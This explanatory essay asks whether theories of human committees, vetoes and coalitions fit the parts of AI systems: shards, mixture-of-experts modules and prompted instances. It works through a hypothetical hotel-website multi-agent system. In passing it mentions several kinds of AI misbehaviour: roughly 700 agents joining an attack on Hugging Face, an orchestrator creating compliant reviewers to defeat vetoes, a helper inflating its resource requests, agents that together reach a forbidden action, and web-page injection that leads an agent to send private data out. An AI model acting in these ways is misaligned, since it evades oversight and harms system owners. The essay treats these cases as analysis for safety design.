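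Suppose there are two outcomes, X and Y. Agent A gives X a probability of 0.8 and agent B gives it 0.4. For X, the square root of 0.8 × 0.4 is 0.566. For Y, the square root of 0.2 × 0.6 is 0.346. The pool therefore gives X a probability of 0.566 / (0.566 + 0.346), or about 0.62.

An agent gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the pool's probabilities than under its own. Here both agents lose. A's expected utility falls from −0.50 (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) to −0.75 (0.62 × ln 0.8 + 0.38 × ln 0.2), and B's falls from −0.67 to −0.76.

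With only two outcomes, two agents that disagree can never both gain. A would gain only if the pool gave X more than 0.8, and B only if it gave X less than 0.4, but the pool always falls between those values. If B had given X 0.6 instead, the pool would be 0.71, so B would gain and A would lose.

With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. Suppose two friends are choosing a restaurant, and each is an agent of this kind:

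| Restaurant | Friend A | Friend B | Logarithmic pool | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.953 | 0.700 |
| Italian | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.150 |
| Indian | 0.001 | 0.299 | 0.024 | 0.150 |

The pool nearly rules out any restaurant that either friend gives almost no chance, which leaves Thai. Each friend's expected utility rises from −0.62 to −0.53. The simple average, or linear pooling, is like picking one friend at random to decide. Each then has a 15 per cent chance of ending up at the restaurant they most want to avoid, and expected utility falls to −1.47. Lee and colleagues prove that under linear pooling no one can gain without someone else losing, however many outcomes there are.

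In this theory, the friends gain relative to what each would get by keeping their usual mixture of choices. Friend A could have reached −0.36 alone by always choosing Thai. A political party deciding whether to join a coalition would instead compare joining with the best it could do outside. The theory's comparison suits a language model better, because software usually picks a model's tokens at random according to their probabilities.

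### One total, many possible members

Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent in their theory can be divided into any number of different subagents. The pool of 0.62 came from agents that gave X probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, but agents that gave it 0.9 and 0.23 would produce the same pool. This is the problem of the ten pizzas again. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the components in their mathematics need not correspond to any circuit or persona in a trained model.

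These results partly support the idea that agency has the same structure at every scale. Replacing one member with smaller members whose pool equals the original leaves the whole unchanged. But a member can gain from joining a group while one of the smaller members inside it loses, much as a political party can benefit from a coalition that hurts one of its factions. Some agents can't form a group in which everyone gains, whatever their weights.

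The paper applies the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful seems to make it easier to bring out a hostile character. Suppose developers give a benevolent persona more weight while keeping the model's overall behaviour close to what it was. If the other personas on the benevolent side keep their weights, an opposing persona must gain weight to offset the change. The proof doesn't show that a particular model contains these personas, or that its training keeps the behaviour close enough for the theorem to apply.

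### Does pooling fit shards, experts and instances?

The theory fits a language model most closely at the last step. The final layer gives each possible token a score, called a logit. Raising *e* to the power of each logit and rescaling the results gives the probabilities, so adding logits multiplies probabilities. When the final logits are a sum of several parts, those parts combine exactly as logarithmic pooling requires.

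Shards could fit the theory if each one raised or lowered the logits separately. Che and Wu's experiments, in which values seemed to share a common scale, are compatible with this. Shard theory's account of bidding also resembles a weighted sum more than a committee with vetoes. But Tanwar and Atanasova found neurons that served two values at once. And when researchers change a persona in the middle of a network, later layers process the change before it reaches the logits, so its effects on them need not add up. Pooling could describe the outcome of a conflict between shards without identifying the shards.

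Experts also add their outputs together, but the resemblance is mostly one of notation, because they add them to the hidden state, which doesn't assign a probability to anything. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the output of an expert in the first layer passes through 47 more layers before the model produces logits. Only a rescaling step and one further calculation separate the output of an expert in the last layer from the logits, but that output is still combined with everything earlier layers computed, and training doesn't score the expert separately.

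Instances produce probabilities over tokens, so an engineer could pool two instances by running them side by side and adding their logits at every step. In the systems described earlier, an orchestrator instead reads its subagents' reports and writes something new, which may contain an option none of them proposed. The theory assumes a fixed list of outcomes, but the three rival instances resolved their conflict by inventing a contest. Linear pooling fits one simple arrangement, in which a scaffold runs several instances and picks one of their answers at random.

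Researchers could use the theory to test a proposed division of a network into shards by removing one of them. A network that gives X a probability of 0.62 could consist of two equally weighted shards that give it 0.8 and 0.4, in which case removing the second should raise the network's output to 0.8. If the shards instead give 0.9 and 0.23, the output should rise to 0.9. Ngo hopes developers will eventually be able to detect lies by monitoring the activity of a network's subagents. They would first need a division that passes tests like this one, because countless others would explain the network's ordinary output equally well.

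## What goes wrong when evidence about one kind is used for another?

No theory can yet identify a system's parts, so people often apply findings about one kind of part to another by analogy. A hypothetical system with all three kinds makes it easier to see where this goes wrong.

Suppose a hotel company uses AI to maintain its booking website. An orchestrator proposes changes, and four helpers review them for speed, security, cost and ease of use. All five instances run on one mixture-of-experts model with 40 layers. Each layer has 64 experts and uses six per token, so the model has 2,560 experts and uses 240 of them for each token. The model may also contain shards, but nobody knows how many.

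Real systems combine prompted instances and mixture-of-experts modules on a larger scale. NVIDIA's documentation for Kimi K2.5 lists 384 experts in each of 60 layers, with eight selected per layer for each token. That makes 23,040 experts, 480 of them selected for each token. Zhang reports that K2.5's orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents, and that K2.6 raised the limit to 300. On its website, Kimi invites users to "deploy a team of experts", including a sceptical venture capitalist, to examine a product launch. These experts are prompted instances, and each runs on a model that contains thousands of mixture-of-experts modules.

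The hotel's five instances all use the same experts. An expert that closes brackets may do so for both the security reviewer and the speed reviewer that disagrees with it, so we can't sort the experts by which side of the argument they are on. Any shards are also in the shared weights, though some might be more active in one instance than in another.

### How many veto players does the hotel's system have?

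The answer depends on whose approval the program requires before a change goes live. In every row below, only the orchestrator can propose a change.

| The program's rule | Who has a veto |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator decides after reading the helpers' reports | The orchestrator |
| All four helpers must approve | The orchestrator and each helper, five in all |
| Any three helpers must approve | The orchestrator; no single helper can block a change, but two together can |
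| All four must approve, but the orchestrator can replace a helper that refuses | In practice, only the orchestrator |
| The hotel's manager must approve | The orchestrator and the manager |

Nous Research's *Mixture of Agents* describes a product that follows the first rule. Several reference models give advice, but a single aggregator model writes the answer and uses the tools, so adding more reference models wouldn't give any of them a veto.

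The fourth rule is particularly risky in the kind of swarm that *SwarmBench* defines, where the set of subagents isn't fixed before the task starts. Unlike a prime minister, who can't create a coalition partner, the orchestrator could create all the reviewers and tell them to approve.

There may be fewer than five vetoes even under the second rule. If all four helpers had the same prompt and always reached the same verdict, three of them would be absorbed. Anyone who can edit the program can abolish a veto in a minute, while a veto set by a constitution is much harder to remove. Neither the number of experts nor the number of shards makes a difference under any of these rules.

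### Is a model with many values cautious?

Governments tend to pass fewer reforms when they need the votes of several parties that disagree. A language model seems to have many values, such as honesty and helpfulness. Someone might conclude that it will be cautious because its actions have to satisfy so many of them.

It is a mistake to say that values inside a network "have to approve" an action, because no single value has a veto. Suppose a caller asks for a guest's room number. Helpfulness adds 3 to the score for giving it out, and privacy subtracts 2. The score rises by 1, so the model becomes more likely to reveal the number. If privacy had a veto, the model would have withheld it.

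Even if every value did have a veto, vetoes would preserve whatever is already happening, whether or not it is safe. Suppose the hotel's website stores scans of guests' passports without encryption, and encrypting them would make the site slightly slower. Under the second rule, the speed reviewer can block the change, leaving the scans unprotected.

A narrower claim about the instances is much more reasonable. If the hotel requires approval from more reviewers, and their aims really differ, it should expect fewer changes to its website. This prediction could fail if the reviewers trade concessions, as ministers in a cabinet could.

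### Do busy experts want more work?

Fadnavis, in *From Mixture of Experts to Mixture of Agents*, writes that during training "each expert competes to handle each input", and that routing reinforces whatever an expert is already good at. A reader who has just learned about Niskanen's bureaus could easily mistake the experts for 64 bureaus in each layer, all trying to get a bigger budget.

A growing share of tokens doesn't show that an expert is ambitious, because the expert has no aim that a larger share would serve. One way to distinguish ambition from mere growth is to look at what the part does to cause the growth. An expert doesn't request more tokens, whereas a bureau that wants a larger budget submits a request and may exaggerate its costs.

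Niskanen's theory might fit one of the hotel's helpers. Suppose the security reviewer asks for 200,000 tokens to check the payment code, although 80,000 would be enough. If the orchestrator can't estimate how many tokens the check needs and must either accept the request or go without the check, it is in the same position as Niskanen's legislature. Whether the helper will exaggerate its needs depends on what its prompt and training lead it to pursue.

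### Does a group of instances show what happens inside one?

In July 2026, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face and coordinated through a message board. If prompted instances can work together, perhaps the values inside a network can form coalitions too.

It is doubtful that those agents formed a coalition, because their aims differed so little. Even if they did, agreement between instances doesn't show how the values inside each one produced a result. Most of the agents ran on the same weights, so they had the same shards, if they had any. Each agent could have contained a conflict between caution and getting a passing score, and that conflict could have been resolved the same way 700 times.

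The agents could also write to each other, and nobody has found a similar way to make agreements inside a network. Evidence that two values favored the same action would not be enough to show that they had formed a coalition. Researchers could look for a value that supports an action it normally opposes, but only while another value is active. They would then have to rule out the simpler explanation that something else in the context had made the action more attractive.

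Even when all the parts are instances, a property of each one may not hold for the group. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal example with two agents, where "unsafe" means that an agent asks to run a forbidden program. Each agent is safe alone, because the first never asks to run anything and the second simply stops. When they can exchange messages, the pair is unsafe. The forbidden request must come from the second agent, after the first agent's messages have changed its context.

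So the hotel couldn't show that its system was safe by testing each of the five instances separately. Since a result about one instance may not hold for five together, a result about 700 instances is poor evidence about values, which are a different kind of part.

### If experts are only matrices, does the human evidence ever apply?

A sceptic might ask why anyone would apply research on committees to AI at all, since the experts in a mixture-of-experts model are only matrices, or grids of numbers.

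The sceptic is right that experts don't seek budgets, but a system built from experts can still have members. A minister can bring down a government even though the minister's neurons have no policies. Similarly, the hotel's security reviewer runs on matrices, but it can read a file that the other reviewers haven't read, and it can stop a change if the program requires its approval.

Some findings about human groups have also held up in experiments with prompted instances, so it is wrong to say that human evidence never applies to them. For example, groups of instances also neglect facts that only one member knows.

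The sceptic could make the weaker claim that instances act like committee members only because they learned from text that people wrote. This may be true, and it would be a reason to expect the resemblance to change as training changes. The finding would still be useful to someone running a group of instances today.

### A case for institutions that mentions experts

Published work also groups the kinds together, though sometimes less carelessly than a short quotation suggests. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that developers should build more systems from agents with deliberately limited abilities, instead of relying on one very capable model. One of their reasons is that people have long experience of designing markets and other institutions. They say a multi-agent system lets developers apply social choice theory, the study of how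 to combine several people's preferences into one decision, in a way that is impossible with a single model. Their next sentence mentions mixture-of-experts models alongside A2A, a protocol that lets agents communicate.

The sentence about mixture-of-experts models concerns only their efficiency. Hyland and colleagues base their case for social choice on components that have partly independent objectives or permissions, and that may belong to different owners. That case would be just as strong without any reference to mixture-of-experts models, so it would be a mistake to quote these two sentences as a proposal that experts vote.

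The grouping matters more in the paper's appendix, which considers when a multi-agent system outperforms a single model with the same resources and counts mixture-of-experts architectures among the areas with promising results. Those results show that a network can save computing by using only some of its weights, not that the hotel would do better with five agents than with one. By the paper's standards, a mixture-of-experts model is closer to a single model, since nobody can let one expert see guests' card details while keeping them from another.

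Their definition of an agent doesn't prevent the confusion, because it is deliberately broad enough to include a calculator as an agent with limited abilities. A mixture-of-experts module might also qualify, but that wouldn't mean it needs a voting rule, any more than a calculator does.

Hyland and colleagues warn that some benefits of using many agents depend on the agents being independent. They cite Condorcet's jury theorem, under which the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided the voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose the hotel's five instances vote on whether a change is safe, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 60 per cent. Someone who mistook the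 240 active experts, which cast no votes, for independent voters would calculate about 99.9 per cent.

Some of the paper's advice would make sense even if the parts had no aims of their own. For example, it recommends that no single agent have access to private data, untrusted web pages and outside communication all at once. A web page can contain instructions that trick an agent into sending private data out. The hotel could follow this advice by giving its helpers different permissions.

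### Agents named after experts

Google Labs' *An Orchestrated Dynamic Mixture of Mixture of Agents* describes MoMoA, an experimental system for writing software that starts from "a Mixture of Agents / Experts". The Experts are instances with prompts such as "Conservative Senior Developer" and "Creative Developer", so the phrase gives prompted instances the same name as mixture-of-experts modules.

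The phrase "mixture of agents" comes from *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which takes the layered design of a mixture-of-experts model and replaces each expert with a whole language model. Each model reads the answers from the previous layer and writes a new one. The paper says that its agents work through prompts, not through a network's internal numbers.

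Experts and prompted agents differ in how their outputs are combined, as well as in size. A router sets the experts' weights before any of them runs, whereas the model that combines the agents' answers reads them first, with a prompt warning that some may be wrong. An agent, unlike an expert, can therefore affect how much its answer counts by giving a good reason for it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also compared combining answers from different models with combining repeated answers from one model. An automated judge preferred the combined answer to one from GPT-4 in 61.3 per cent of cases when it drew on six different models, and in 56.7 per cent when it drew on six answers from the same model. The judge preferred a single answer to GPT-4's in 47.8 per cent of cases. These models are old, but the comparison is relevant to the hotel, whose instances all share a model. The evidence is about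 instances and does not depend on the analogy with experts.

*Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a learned router that decides which agents to run in each context. This is a borderline case because the selection method comes from mixture-of-experts models, but the router selects prompted agents, such as a mathematical analyst with a calculator and a search engine. An agent that uses the search engine may gain private information, even though the router decides whether that agent runs.

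MoMoA's argument doesn't depend on the grouping either, because it concerns only instances. Google Labs compares the system to a human team whose members check each other's work. It gives most of its agents separate chat histories and tells the Experts to question each other's assumptions. Calling the Experts "Reviewers" instead wouldn't weaken the argument.

MoMoA is also a good real system for counting vetoes. Two Experts work on each task until they agree it is complete. The Orchestrator keeps assigning tasks until it declares the project finished, and then a validation phase has to pass. A normal finish therefore needs the consent of the Orchestrator and of the Experts in each phase. An Overseer, which runs about every 15 minutes, can restart or abandon the project, but its consent isn't needed if the project finishes between checks.

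These vetoes differ somewhat from those in a parliament because the Experts edit files while they work. If they don't agree that a task is complete, their edits still remain. If validation fails, the Orchestrator assigns more work. Disagreement is therefore more likely to delay the work than to preserve the original program, and Google Labs accepts that MoMoA is slow.

The comparison with a human team is weakest on independence and aims. Google Labs says a mistake has to get past several independent reviews, because the reviewers don't share a chat history. Separate histories remove one source of shared mistakes, but instances of the same model may still miss the same errors. The two Experts in a phase also exchange messages throughout. Google Labs observes that language models tend to accept criticism even when they were right. If the Conservative Developer gives in whenever the Creative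 Developer objects, only the Creative Developer has an effective veto. The system's developers could test for this by giving each Expert a false objection and seeing whether it changes its answer.

Researchers also describe mixture-of-experts modules in words that suit agents. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe a "Standing Committee" of experts and write that some experts "simply refuse to specialize". One of their own measurements fits this language badly, because changing a single setting removed most of the committee's members, and a coalition of parties isn't normally that unstable. When they reduced the number of experts that OLMoE uses per token from eight to six, only 39 per cent of the original members remained. With four, 17 per cent remained. Part of this turnover comes from the definition, since the number of experts in use also sets how highly a member must rank.

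Load balancing may hold a model back by spreading work too evenly. Engineers could test this by training the same model with and without the load-balancing penalty and comparing the results, but that wouldn't tell us whether the model's experts can refuse anything.

### What to state before citing human evidence

Before applying a finding about institutions, an author should state which kind of part the claim concerns, which condition the finding relies on, and what observation shows that the part meets it. For the hotel's system, this might look as follows:

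| Claim | Kind of part | Condition relied on | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring the speed reviewer's approval will reduce the number of changes | Instance | An aim of its own and the power to refuse | It rejects changes that the others accept, even with the same information, and the program then blocks them |
| A second security reviewer will catch faults that the first misses | Instance | Independence | The two miss different faults when someone plants a set of known ones |
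| Busy experts will resist load balancing | Expert | An aim of its own | Nobody has found one; training adjusts experts to reduce the whole model's loss |
| Honesty and helpfulness have made a deal | Shard | The ability to make agreements | Nobody has found one; each value would have to support something it normally opposes because the other does the same |

The observation has to come from the same system or one very like it. A test of two reviewers that run on different models wouldn't show that the hotel's two reviewers are independent, because the hotel's reviewers share weights. The claim in the first row also loses its support if the hotel later lets the orchestrator replace any reviewer that refuses, even though the reviewers and their prompts haven't changed.
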